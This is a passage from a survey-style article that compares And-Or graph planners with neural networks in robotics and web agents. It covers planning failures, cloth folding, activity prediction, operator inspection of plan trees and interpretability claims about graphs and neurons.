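The graph also has a node for failure. When the planner reaches it, the program attaches a new copy of the whole graph there, with the leaves updated to match what the robot now sees. Mastrogiovanni and Thomas give the example of a robot that tries to put an object into a storage bay and finds the bay occupied. Simplified, the expansion would go like this:

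| Copy of the graph | What the robot believes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the bay is free | tries to place the object, and finds something in the way |
| 2 | the bay is occupied | moves the obstacle out |
| 3 | the bay is free | places the object |

The robot can only add sub-tasks built from actions already in the graph, such as moving an obstacle. Mastrogiovanni and Thomas describe the outcomes it can handle as uncertain but foreseen. If the bay's door had jammed and the graph had no action for a jammed door, adding another copy of the same graph wouldn't have helped.

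The program can also respond incorrectly to a failure. If the motion planner finds no path, the program proceeds as if an object were blocking the way. But a motion planner can also fail because it runs out of time, and Mastrogiovanni and Thomas assume that it always has enough. If that were wrong, the robot would start moving objects that weren't in its way.

They tested the planner on a simulated two-armed robot. One test was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the robot moves a stack of disks between three rods, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The robot often had to change its plan because an arm couldn't reach a rod or another disk was in the way.

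| Disks | Fewest possible moves | Copies of the graph | Task planning | Motion planning, both arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7 | 0.8 s | 217 s |
| 4 | 15 | 31 | 3.3 s | 432 s |
| 5 | 31 | 61 | 15.2 s | 868 s |
| 6 | 63 | 140 | 59.7 s | 1,696 s |

In the other test, the robot prepared a laboratory experiment. It moved containers aside to reach some samples, put the samples in a steriliser and then a heating unit, and cleaned the glassware. Expanding and searching the graph took about 8 seconds, and planning the movements took nearly 500.

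Task planning with the graph thus took little time compared with motion planning. But between three and six disks, task planning time grew more than seventyfold and motion planning time only about eightfold, so task planning might not remain the smaller share on much longer tasks. Mastrogiovanni and Thomas report no success rates and no comparison with another planner.

### Space and cause without And-Or nodes

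Some recent systems keep the spatial and causal parts of an STC-AOG but drop the And-Or structure. *RoboStream* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to choose a robot arm's next action. The model is given a graph of the scene, with each object's position and shape and the distances between objects, and a log of what changed, when, where and because of which action. Before each action, the model reviews both records and checks whether the action's preconditions hold. If they don't, it makes a new plan.

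The log is most useful when an object is out of sight. In one test, a real robot had to hide a block under a cup, do something else and then put everything back. RoboStream succeeded in 88.9% of attempts, while two systems without such a log never did. On the most difficult block structures, RoboStream succeeded in 44.4% of attempts and the other two in 11.1% each. These percentages fit nine attempts per system on each task, so the block-building result would be four successes for RoboStream and one for each of the others.

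RoboStream's average success rate was 90.5% on eight long simulated tasks, with 25 attempts at each. It fell to 14.5% when Huang and colleagues removed the scene graph and the log. As with the bottle robot, this is strong evidence that the robot needs a memory, but not that the memory has to be a graph.

*GraphThink* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write causal rules in advance by listing the preconditions and effects of 12 household sub-tasks, such as picking something up or heating it. The program then draws an arrow from one sub-task to another if the effects of the first satisfy the preconditions of the second. Picking up an apple leaves it in the robot's hand, and putting it down requires it to be there, so an arrow runs from picking up to putting down. No arrow runs from one pick-up to another, because the hand is already full.

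When a language model proposes a plan, ordinary code checks every step against the graph's arrows and sends any errors back for correction, up to three times. Li and colleagues also trained the model by rewarding plans that followed the arrows. On long tasks, the trained model planned correctly 86.3% of the time before any corrections, compared with 44.6% without these rewards.

This measure favours GraphThink, because any plan that broke the graph's rules counted as wrong. The ALFRED results are more independent, because an agent has to carry out the whole task. GraphThink completed 68.5% of the test tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 62.4% for the best earlier system given the same instructions.

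Each arrow covers only two neighbouring steps, so the arrows can't ensure that the result of something the robot did five steps ago still holds, or that the plan does what the user asked for. Li and colleagues therefore added a separate reward for following the instruction, to stop the model from learning to write legal but irrelevant plans.

None of these five systems is a full STC-AOG. They keep different parts of one:

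| System | Spatial | Temporal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructuredAgent | none, though it keeps a table of candidate products and their features | And-Or tree of sub-goals | none, only whether each step succeeded |
| ReAcTree | list of where it last saw each object | tree with sequence, fallback and parallel nodes | none |
| Expanding And-Or graph | positions of objects and the robot, stored outside the graph | routes through the graph from the starting facts to the goal | states that each action needs and produces |
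| RoboStream | scene graph | log of past events, but no graph of the plan | log of which action caused each change |
| GraphThink | scene graph of relevant objects | which sub-task may follow which | preconditions and effects of each sub-task |

The causal column is empty for both systems that use a tree written by a language model. Their trees can show that a step failed, but no node records what the step needed to succeed.

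### What an operator can see in the tree

A reader can find mistakes in these trees. Lobo and colleagues print the finished tree for a shopping task that asks for shoes and a purse in each of three colours. The model wrote the search for purses as an Or-node, which treats the colours as alternatives, but the task needs all three. So the code marked the node as successful after the agent searched for a peach purse. Later sub-goals made up for the missing colours, but someone who knew the difference between And and Or could have corrected the node as soon as it appeared.

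Lobo and colleagues also show how an operator can correct a plan before the agent carries it out. In their example, the task is to find a driving route from the home city of the 1980 Super Bowl champions to that of the 1991 champions. The agent's plan starts at the map, with Pittsburgh and Washington as the endpoints, and has no step for finding out who won. The operator adds three sub-goals: look up the 1980 champions and their city, do the same for 1991, and return to the map. The agent then finds the correct route, from Pittsburgh to East Rutherford, New Jersey.

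The operator only had to notice that the plan had no step for checking, which didn't require knowing who had won. But the tree doesn't show where "Washington" came from. The model may have guessed, or it may have dated one champion by season and the other by calendar year, since Washington won the title for the 1991 season in a game played in January 1992. The tree contains the sub-goals that the agent adopted, but not what led the model to propose them. The code stores a written reason with each node, but the same model writes it, and it may not be a faithful account.

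This example is an illustration. Lobo and colleagues didn't test how often operators would catch such errors, but they did test whether the tree helps language models explain failures. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to diagnose each agent's failures on 15 tasks that both StructuredAgent and AgentOccam had failed, using the agent's full record. For StructuredAgent, the record included the tree, with each node marked as successful, failed, pruned or visited. Two other models then compared the diagnoses without knowing which agent each one was about. Leaving out ties, they preferred the StructuredAgent diagnosis 78.5% of the time overall, and 90.1% of the time for how precisely it located the failure.

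The tree probably made failures easier to locate, but this is less certain than the test results suggest. The hundreds of verdicts all concern the same 15 tasks, and nobody checked whether the preferred diagnoses were correct. The two agents also failed in different ways, and StructuredAgent's failures may have been easier to explain. A fairer test would give the same StructuredAgent record to one reader with the tree and to another without it.

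Approving a plan in advance is harder when the tree grows during the task. When the web agent starts, its tree has only a root and the first few sub-goals, and the model writes the rest as the pages load. An operator who wants to approve every step has to watch the whole run, which averages 43 browser actions on a hard shopping task. Mastrogiovanni and Thomas's robot may attach 140 copies of its graph, but every copy contains the same actions, so a mission planner can review all the actions before launch.

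## The same tasks done by deep networks

An operator can read and correct the tree that a web agent writes. Many robots now work without such a plan, using a deep neural network to turn camera images directly into movements. Several tasks from the earlier sections also have a neural version, so we can compare how much each approach needs from people, how often it succeeds and how it fails. But researchers have run few systems both ways on the same equipment. One of them is the bottle robot, which did best with a graph and a network together.

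### Folding crumpled cloth

*SSFold* learned from recordings of people's hands. A program tracked the thumb and index finger, and recorded a pick-up point when they met and a release point when they separated. In 21 hours, the researchers collected 800 recordings of people folding towels, T-shirts and shorts that started out crumpled. The trained network uses each new view of the cloth to predict where the robot's single arm should pick up and release it. The network has no named steps such as "fold the left sleeve" and no record of its earlier movements.

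The system contains a graph of the cloth, not of the task. The nodes are small patches of visible surface, and the links join patches that are close together or that the program infers are connected in the fabric. Without this graph, the robot folded two T-shirts in six attempts instead of four.

The table shows how many of 12 attempts succeeded when the cloth started out crumpled. PickToPlace is an earlier network that also learned from human demonstrations. People succeeded every time.

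| Fold | SSFold | PickToPlace |
|---|---|---|
| One corner to the opposite corner | 12 | 12 |
| Two corners to the centre | 11 | 10 |
| Two folds into a smaller triangle | 11 | 10 |
| Four corners to the centre | 6 | 4 |
| Shorts | 9 | 7 |
| T-shirt | 8 | 4 |

With so few attempts, even the difference on T-shirts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22 by Fisher's exact test). The paper's abstract presents higher success rates for some folds, such as 83.3% for shorts, as results from crumpled cloth. These rates mostly match those from a separate set of tests in which the cloth was already flat.

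The robot did worst on the fold with the most steps. A small error with one corner can make the network start flattening the cloth again and never finish the fold. A planner with an And-Or graph would record that two corners were done, but it would still need to detect whether one of them had come undone.

### Robots in laundromats and homes

SSFold only folds cloth. A vision-language-action model is a more general neural network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. The company Physical Intelligence trained one such model on human demonstrations, then on the robot's own attempts and on corrections from people. *π∗0.6* (2025) reports that the robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. In the published version, Amin and colleagues (2026) add that this training more than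 doubled the speed of work on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

By February 2026, a robot running a related model was folding customers' clothes in a laundromat. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that the robot ran without human help 92% of the time. The other 8% would come to about 38 minutes in an eight-hour day. Remote staff step in when the robot needs help, according to a post on Physical Intelligence's website. The 92% figure measures working time, not how many garments the robot folded well.

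The robot maker Figure first had a humanoid fold towels in 2025. It reused a network design from its logistics work and changed only the training data, according to its *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*. Its newer model, Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes it had never been in. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (爱范儿, *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*, 2026), or 56%, compared with 9% for a model that hadn't first trained on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026).

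腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology), in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, explains that in these tests the robot got no credit for finishing part of a task, and a single safety intervention counted as a failure. The model had already been trained on all three tasks elsewhere, so Figure's term "zero-shot" applies only to the new homes and objects. The robot was also slow. In the demonstration video described in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了* (2026), it took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

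Adapting a general model to fold clothes still takes hours of demonstrations. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used 6.5 hours for one clothes-folding task and tested the robot only on the kinds of scenes and objects it had trained on. *DeMaVLA* (2026) used 37 hours for four kinds of item, including 21.9 hours for shirts. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence offers to adapt models for other companies, which still have to supply the data.

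In the folding tests of *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026), neural robots sometimes repeated an action after the shirt had reached the intended shape, apparently because they didn't recognise that the step was complete. In a causal graph, "both sleeves are in" would be a named fluent that an inspector could look up, although its detector could make the same mistake.

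### Why the folding results can't be compared directly

No benchmark covers both the graph-based folding robots and the neural ones. They folded different garments from different starting positions, and the researchers judged the results in different ways.

| | Graph-based robots, 2015–2020 | SSFold, 2024 | Vision-language-action models, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | a few, or 30 per virtual scene | 800 | 6.5 to 37 hours, after large-scale training on other data |
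| What people designed | perception, force model or basic movements | hand tracking and the pick-and-place movement | the network, the training process and the choice of data |
| Reported success | no success rates | 8 of 12 crumpled T-shirts | 56% of whole chores in new homes (Figure) |
| New situations | other garments, partly in simulation | fabrics of other colours, shapes and stiffness | new homes and new objects |
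| Typical failure | errors in perception or movement that the graph doesn't show | one bad fold restarts the flattening | missing an edge, or repeating a finished step |

The graph-based robots needed far fewer demonstrations, partly because engineers had already supplied much of the skill. Shukla and colleagues' robot, for instance, relied on a ready-made folding algorithm. There is much stronger evidence for the neural robots than for the graph-based ones that they work outside a laboratory.

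*VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a low-cost benchmark that other laboratories can rebuild, now makes a shared test feasible. One of its tasks is folding a towel in half. The robot succeeds if it folds more than 50% of the towel over on itself and returns its arm to the starting position. A graph-based robot could attempt this too, but a single fold needs hardly any planning, so the task would mostly compare how well the robots see and grip.

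### Predicting what a person will do next

Researchers have compared And-Or graphs and deep networks directly on predicting people's actions. *Predicting Human Activities Using Stochastic Grammar* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2017) used a spatial-temporal And-Or graph to follow activities such as making cereal or microwaving food. The temporal part, which the program learned from labelled videos, records the order of the steps. The spatial part breaks each step into the person's action, the objects involved and how the person uses them.

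They tested it on 120 videos of four people, training on three people at a time and testing on the fourth. The table shows the percentage of correct labels for the current moment and for the next three seconds.

| Method | Action now | Action next | Use of object now | Use of object next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 36.4 | 24.1 | 42.3 | 31.2 |
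| Image network (VGG-16) | 46.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Conditional random field | 70.3 | 49.6 | 85.4 | 67.2 |
| And-Or graph | 76.5 | 55.2 | 82.4 | 73.5 |

The graph far outperformed the neural networks, but most of this lead wasn't specific to And-Or graphs. The conditional random field, a statistical model with hand-designed links between people and objects, scored within about six points of it on actions. The neural baselines were trained on only about 90 videos each time, and VGG-16 received the image without the body-position measurements that the graph used. The graph-based system also used neural networks to detect actions and objects. The experiment is therefore good evidence for adding structure to neural detectors when data are scarce, but not for replacing them.

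The structure helped most when it corrected a poor detector. In one video of a person stacking objects, it raised the accuracy of action labels from 50.9% to 86.7%. However, the detectors often produced a sequence that the grammar didn't allow, and an ordinary parser can't continue when that happens. The program instead generated many valid sequences and used the one that had the most steps in common with the detected sequence, in the same order but not necessarily consecutive.

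Suppose the detectors report "reach, pour, move, place", which the grammar forbids. The valid sequence "reach, move, pour, move, place" contains all four steps in that order, while "reach, open, place" contains only two. The program would choose the first valid sequence and predict from it. This keeps the program running, but it also makes the program treat any truly new activity as the nearest familiar one.

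Zhu's group soon replaced this remedy with the generalized Earley parser, which the bottle robot also used. Recent robots such as RoboStream interpret the scene with a vision-language model already trained on large amounts of other data, so the neural baselines' 2017 scores are weak evidence of what a network can predict today.

### A graph that writes training examples

In *Neural Task Planning with And-Or Graph Representations*, Chen and colleagues trained a network to list the actions for a task, such as making tea, from a picture of a room. Their 215 labelled examples for 12 tasks were too few to cover all the ways of doing the tasks, so they used hand-drawn And-Or graphs to produce more examples.

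The process has three steps:

1. A small recurrent network learns from the 215 examples to choose a branch at each Or-node. For "pour a cup of water", it looks at the picture and decides between the water dispenser and the pot. The program then deletes the other branch and moves on to the next Or-node.
2. This network makes the choices for new pictures, which gives 2,600 more action sequences.
3. A separate network, the planner, learns from both sets of examples to write the whole sequence directly, without using the graph.

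Some of the generated sequences are wrong, so the planner starts with those the branch-choosing network was most confident about and adds the others gradually. This raised its final accuracy from 92.9% to 93.7%.

The researchers also tested three related tasks for which they had drawn graphs but labelled no examples. A plan counted as correct only if every action was right.

| Method | 12 labelled tasks | 3 related tasks |
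|---|---|---|
| Planner, labelled examples only | 88.1% | 22.1% |
| Planner, plus examples it generated itself | 91.5% | 70.0% |
| Planner, plus examples from the graph | 93.7% | 85.3% |
| Branch-choosing network, used as the planner | 91.8% | 82.8% |

On the labelled tasks, more than half of the improvement over the basic planner came from having more examples of any kind. The graph mattered more on the related tasks, where it supplied information that the other planners never received. For example, a person had already written into the graph how to make tea with water from the pot, so the network didn't have to infer it.

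The last row compares a readable planner, which chooses branches of the graph, with a less readable one, which writes the sequence freely. With only the 215 labelled examples, the branch-choosing planner was more accurate (91.8% against 88.1%). When both networks also had the 2,600 generated examples, the free planner was more accurate by 1.3 percentage points (93.7% against 92.4%). However, the branch-choosing planner can only produce plans that the graph permits, whereas the free planner could write a sequence that nobody had approved.

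The researchers gave both networks the location and state of every object, which made the tasks easier than they would be for a real robot. Language models now do much of this kind of planning, as in the household agents of the previous section. GraphThink keeps part of the older idea by using a graph of permitted steps to train its language model.

### Does explainability cost performance?

Gunning and Aha illustrate DARPA's premise of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability with a chart they call "notional". It plots neural networks, decision trees, And-Or graphs and other methods by learning performance and explainability, but it has no units, dataset or measurements. The chart shows what the programme's designers expected, so it isn't evidence that an And-Or graph performs worse than a network on any particular task.

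In her 2018 paper on readable models, Rudin called the necessary trade-off a myth and criticised this chart in particular. She asked which algorithms could have produced it, and whether it was fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She found that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data are meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of past offences. In one of her examples, a few if-then rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used.

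She also argued that readability can improve accuracy over the course of a project. People who understand a model can find errors in it or in the data, correct them and retrain it. A chart that compares finished models on a fixed dataset would not show this improvement.

One objection is that a robot starts with pixels, which mean nothing individually, rather than with meaningful quantities. Rudin accepted that deep networks dominate computer vision, but pointed to a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples, and was about as accurate as ordinary networks. Another objection is that a good readable model may exist but be hard to find. Rudin acknowledged that building one can take a lot of computation and expert time. For cloth, someone would have to name the states of a crumpled shirt, which Liu and colleagues' program did only roughly.

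By the time the programme ended in 2021, DARPA had evidence that explanation methods could improve performance. Turek reports on one such method, Guided Zoom, in his slides from that year, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. It checks whether a network relies on the same kind of visual evidence as it did in training.

| Images | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
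| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

These gains don't settle the dispute with Rudin, and Turek's slides still include the notional chart. Guided Zoom uses an explanation technique to correct a network's answers, but the network is no easier to understand. The programme's experiments with about 12,700 participants also showed that explanations improve people's work only when the task is hard enough for them to need help.

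Results for a recent robot model are similarly mixed. *LM-X* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model that also predicts its progress, the current event and its own uncertainty. Across seven real-world tasks with 20 trials each, it succeeded 73.5% of the time on average, compared with 50.7% for the best rival. The models had trained on different data beforehand, so these extra predictions may not be the reason for the difference. On four of the seven tasks, the version that did best in validation didn't pass the event prediction to the part of the network that chooses movements, so an operator could read the name of an event that had no direct influence on what the robot did next.

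### The argument for small data

In *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), Zhu's group argued that deep learning researchers were wrong to train networks on huge datasets for single narrow tasks, such as naming the object in a picture. The group called for "small data for big tasks", in which one system with common sense would handle many tasks after little training.

A picture of a kettle doesn't directly show what it is for (function), whether it would tip over (physics), what the person reaching for it wants (intent), what would make the water boil (causality) or why tea is worth making (utility). The paper compares these to dark matter because they can't be seen directly but explain what is visible. It argues that a system that represented them could reuse the same knowledge across tasks. For example, a system that understood that a container needs an opening and a solid bottom could use a vase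 to carry water without having seen anyone do so.

Large models have since undermined half of this contrast. A single network can now do many tasks, but this took more data rather than less. For example, Figure compared two models with the same design and task-specific data that differed only in their earlier training on human behaviour, which raised the success rate from 9% to 56%. After such training, a new task needs less task-specific data, which is part of the goal set out in the 2020 paper.

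But the total is enormous. According to 腾讯科技, Figure's dataset grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, and the company has committed $3.5 billion of computing power to training its models. A person can learn to fold a towel from one demonstration, but only after years of handling cloth and other objects. The graph-based robots also started with rules and movements that engineers wrote. All three can learn from a few demonstrations because of what they had beforehand, so the number of demonstrations alone is a poor measure of how efficiently they learn.

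The paper's concern about understanding has held up better. A network can complete a task by relying on a regularity in its training data that is unrelated to why the task works. Success rates alone won't reveal this if the test data shares that regularity.

### A scene graph inside a neural robot

Mattes, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, found apparent examples of this by putting a graph inside the network. Their system is a compromise between a readable planner and a robot controlled by an ordinary neural network. It converts the camera images into a scene graph with a node for each object, and the network learns which nodes to keep. Those nodes are its only source of information about the scene when it selects a movement.

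SIR scores all the nodes and discards the low-scoring ones before the graph neural network passes information between neighbouring nodes. If SIR removed the microwave after this exchange, information about the microwave could remain in the nodes next to it. The remaining graph limits what can influence the robot, unlike the tea-making robot's parse graph, which a separate program draws afterwards.

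Mattes and colleagues tested it on 24 simulated kitchen tasks. The table gives average success rates for all the tasks and for three groups of them.

| Input to the network | All 24 tasks | Levers | Drawers | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 14.8% | 23.7% | 49.8% | 1.2% |
| Full scene graph | 17.0% | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0.1% |
| Scene graph with selected nodes (SIR) | 19.5% | 48.5% | 46.3% | 0.1% |

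Here, SIR, the more readable design, did better on average than both the opaque image-based network and the full graph. When the researchers added three to nine unfamiliar objects to the scene, SIR's average success rate barely changed, while the image-based network's fell by 3.3 percentage points.

However, SIR had help that a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have. In the main tests, it got the exact outline of every object from the simulator. The researchers also set how many nodes to keep for each task, and training rewarded the network for keeping objects relevant to the instruction. All the systems failed most of the tasks, and none could reliably pick something up and put it down. A difference of under five points between systems with such low success rates doesn't show that scene graphs would improve a robot that already folds laundry in people's homes.

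The selected nodes were most informative when they left out the object the robot had to move. In one task, the robot had to close the door of a cabinet or a microwave. SIR discarded both doors and kept almost only the nodes for the robot's body and gripper, yet it succeeded more often than a version that usually kept the doors. Mattes and colleagues conclude that the doors were in such predictable places that the robot could learn a fixed movement. In another task, a version of the system closed a drawer 81% of the time, although it selected the drawer only 11% of the time.

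The graph gives an engineer a reason to doubt that the robot has learned to close drawers, despite its 81% success rate. The engineer can see this before the robot encounters a kitchen with a different layout. A readable plan with a node called "close the drawer" wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the name would have been correct.

The graph doesn't prove that the robot ignores the door, either. Each node carries information from a rectangle of the image around its object, and the rectangle around the robot's arm could include part of the door behind it. The graph also shows only which objects the network could use, not what it did with them or which step it was on. To check the explanation, an engineer could move the door and see whether the robot still reached for the door's old position.

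## Why a graph may be easier to inspect, and where this fails

The scene graph in Mattes and colleagues' robot gave engineers a reason to doubt the robot's 81% success rate at closing a drawer. More generally, supporters of And-Or graphs expect people to learn what a robot will do, and why, more reliably by reading its graph than by examining a network's weights. This argument has six premises, each of which holds for some of the systems in the earlier sections and fails for others.

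Being symbolic isn't enough to make a model readable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he separated three kinds of transparency:

- Simulatability: a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every step from input to output in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
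- Algorithmic transparency: people understand how the learning method behaves, for example that it always reaches the same solution.

A list of rules or a decision tree can fail the first test by being too long. Lipton argues that rule-based systems aren't intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. An And-Or graph is a set of rewriting rules, so the same argument applies to it. Learned graphs can also fail the third test. The bottle robot's learning program stopped when no single addition improved the graph, which doesn't guarantee that it had found the best graph.

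### People can name what each node stands for

An inspector can check what "twist" or "kettle plugged in" refers to by looking at the robot or the kitchen, whereas the weights of a neural network have no names to check.

However, the name has no effect on what the robot does. If the movement under "twist" only rubbed the cap, the label would still be "twist". Designers usually choose the names and much else. Marfil and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues set the cooking robot's graph and parameters by hand.

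A number beside a clear name can also mislead. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The 0.7 on the kettle in the tea graph could have a similar problem. Suppose adults make two thirds of the tea and use the kettle 90% of the time, while children make the rest and use it 30% of the time. The correct figure for the household is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7, but neither adults nor children use the kettle 70% of the time.

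Even so, naming a node makes it easier to test. A tester can show the robot a hundred kettles, half of them unplugged, and count how often the "plugged in" node is correct. To test one of the bottle robot's eight unnamed numbers in this way, the tester would first have to propose a meaning for it.

### The graph lists the alternatives

An Or-node shows the options a robot didn't choose, which an inspector can't see just by watching it move. In an example from Marfil and colleagues, a robot that has to pick up a trolley can either do so itself or ask a person to put the trolley on its pallet truck. If the robot asks, an inspector can see from the Or-node that it could also have picked up the trolley itself.

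The inspector can't see options that nobody put in the graph, such as pushing the trolley. The Or-node also doesn't record why the robot chose a branch. If the robot asked for help because it had too little space, the graph would show this only if the designer had made free space a precondition of lifting. To work out whether lifting would have succeeded, the robot would have to simulate the branch it rejected. Marfil and colleagues place this kind of reasoning on the highest of three levels, above predicting the effects of one's own actions.

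Neural networks can list alternatives too, as the bottle robot's touch network does, but a low probability doesn't rule out an action. If the trolley robot had a fixed graph with no "ask a person" branch, a reader would know that it would never ask. A reader couldn't be sure of this if a language model could add nodes during the task, as in StructuredAgent.

### The robot can check preconditions before it acts

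An inspector can read the cooking robot's preconditions, such as that a plate is on the counter, before the robot starts. A designer can add others, such as keeping the knife still while a hand is near it.

In a real kitchen, though, a neural network would probably have to detect the plate and the hand, so the robot could apply clear rules to wrong facts. Suppose each detector is right 95% of the time and a plan needs 20 independent checks. The chance that all of them are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With detectors that are right 99% of the time, it is still only about 82%.

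Named checks make such errors easier to find and correct. The robot can record the result of each check, and an engineer can compare that record with the camera footage. The engineer can also replace one detector without retraining anything else. For the kettle, a sensor in the socket would be more reliable than a camera. Using both would help further if they failed independently. Two independent sensors that each miss an unplugged kettle 5% of the time would both miss it only 0.25% of the time. Two cameras in the same bad light would help much less because they would often fail together.

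### A local edit has a predictable effect

If an engineer deletes "run the microwave" from the tea graph, no plan will use the microwave. Changing a few weights in a neural network could affect behaviour unrelated to tea.

But designers often let several tasks share part of a graph. Suppose tea, coffee and soup all use "fetch a cup", which lets the robot take a cup from the shelf or the dishwasher. Someone notices that the robot is serving tea in dirty cups and deletes the dishwasher branch. If the shelf is empty one day in ten, the robot will now fail at all three tasks on those days. Giving each task its own copy of "fetch a cup" would limit the failures to tea, but the graph would be larger and engineers would have to make every correction three times.

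Edits can also spread within a single task. Pruning one of StructuredAgent's nodes can remove later steps too, as in the recipe search. Lobo and colleagues also have the language model review the tree after every browser action, and it may then prune branches or reword nodes. The tree may therefore change again soon after an operator corrects it.

In a fixed graph, the effects of a change at least follow links that a program can trace. Before deleting the dishwasher branch, the engineer could list every task that uses it. The engineer couldn't get a comparable list from a network's weights, although researchers are getting better at predicting what some changes inside a network will do.

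### Reading the graph reveals the cause

The bottle robot chooses each action by searching its graph, so the graph helps cause its behaviour. The first choice depends on the graph alone, because Edmonds and colleagues' program has no touch reading yet and gives every action the same probability. Later choices also depend on the touch network.

This premise is false for a graph that merely accompanies a network, such as Bauer and colleagues' graph of behaviours. Lipton describes a similar arrangement that uses words instead of a graph. One model learned to choose actions, and a second learned to explain the strategy by imitating human players' explanations. Such an explanation can be plausible without describing what the first model did. Lipton warns that designers who tune explanations to satisfy people may produce misleading ones, intentionally or not.

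An engineer can test whether a graph controls a robot or only describes it by editing the graph. Suppose the engineer deletes "pinch" from the graph and hands the robot a bottle that it would normally pinch. If the robot stops pinching, the graph was controlling that choice; otherwise, it was only a description. Unplugging the kettle tests only whether the graph predicts the robot's behaviour, and a graph drawn by an outside observer could do that too.

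### A person can survey the whole graph

A person can look at every node in a graph that fits on a page. A hypothetical household robot with some number of chores shows how long this stays practical. Each chore has three steps, and the robot can do each step in two ways. The graph has one And-node at the top, an And-node for each chore, an Or-node for each step and two terminal nodes below each Or-node. The "pairs" in the table are combinations of two options from different steps, such as boiling the kettle and taking a cup from the dishwasher.

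| Chores | Nodes | Pairs of options | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 101 | 1,740 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 20 | 201 | 7,080 | about 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | 1,001 | 179,400 | about 10⁹⁰ |

At ten seconds per item, an inspector could read the nodes for ten chores in 17 minutes and check the pairs in just under five hours, but checking the plans would take 340 years. If the robot could also do the ten chores in any order, the same nodes would produce 3,628,800 times as many plans.

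Checking the pairs would catch a kettle and a microwave that overload the same circuit, but not a problem that takes three appliances.

Inspecting one plan at a time doesn't reduce the work much. Lipton distinguishes between the size of a model and the amount of computation behind one output, which can be very different in a decision tree. A tree with 1,024 possible outcomes may have 2,047 nodes, but each decision passes through only ten tests. In an And-Or graph, however, an And-node requires all its children, so one plan for the ten chores contains 71 of the graph's 101 nodes.

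A program can answer some questions about all the plans without listing them, provided someone thinks to ask. To find the longest time any plan could take, it works upward from the terminal nodes, adding the times at every And-node and keeping the larger one at every Or-node. If each step takes either two minutes or five, the answer for ten chores is 150 minutes, and the program visits each node once. When the answer depends on combinations of choices, such as which appliances are running together, the program has to keep track of those combinations and saves less work.

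### What people can now read inside a network

For years, neural networks seemed hard to inspect because most of their internal units appeared to be unreadable. Each of these units, called neurons, outputs a single number, and many responded to things that had nothing in common. The best-known example, in an image network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts.

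In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find some of the original examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, and that other neurons look muddled because they have grown from one concept into related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

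From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figures depend on how many weak responses the auditor includes and on what counts as "one thing", and he calls his essay a working hypothesis.

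In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) then tested how well a short description captures what a neuron does. AI agents wrote descriptions for neurons in a newer Qwen model. Using only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, though it was tested against random text, which is easier to rule out than closely related passages. In a stricter test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong responses with ones simulated from the description. This recovered 73% of the performance that such a replacement could restore. They also found that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

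A neuron's effect on the output may be easier to understand than the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases. In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

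Critics doubt that this makes networks understandable. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may both be reasonable, because knowing what each neuron does is different from knowing what they do together. Similarly, understanding each of the household graph's 101 nodes is different from understanding its billion plans.

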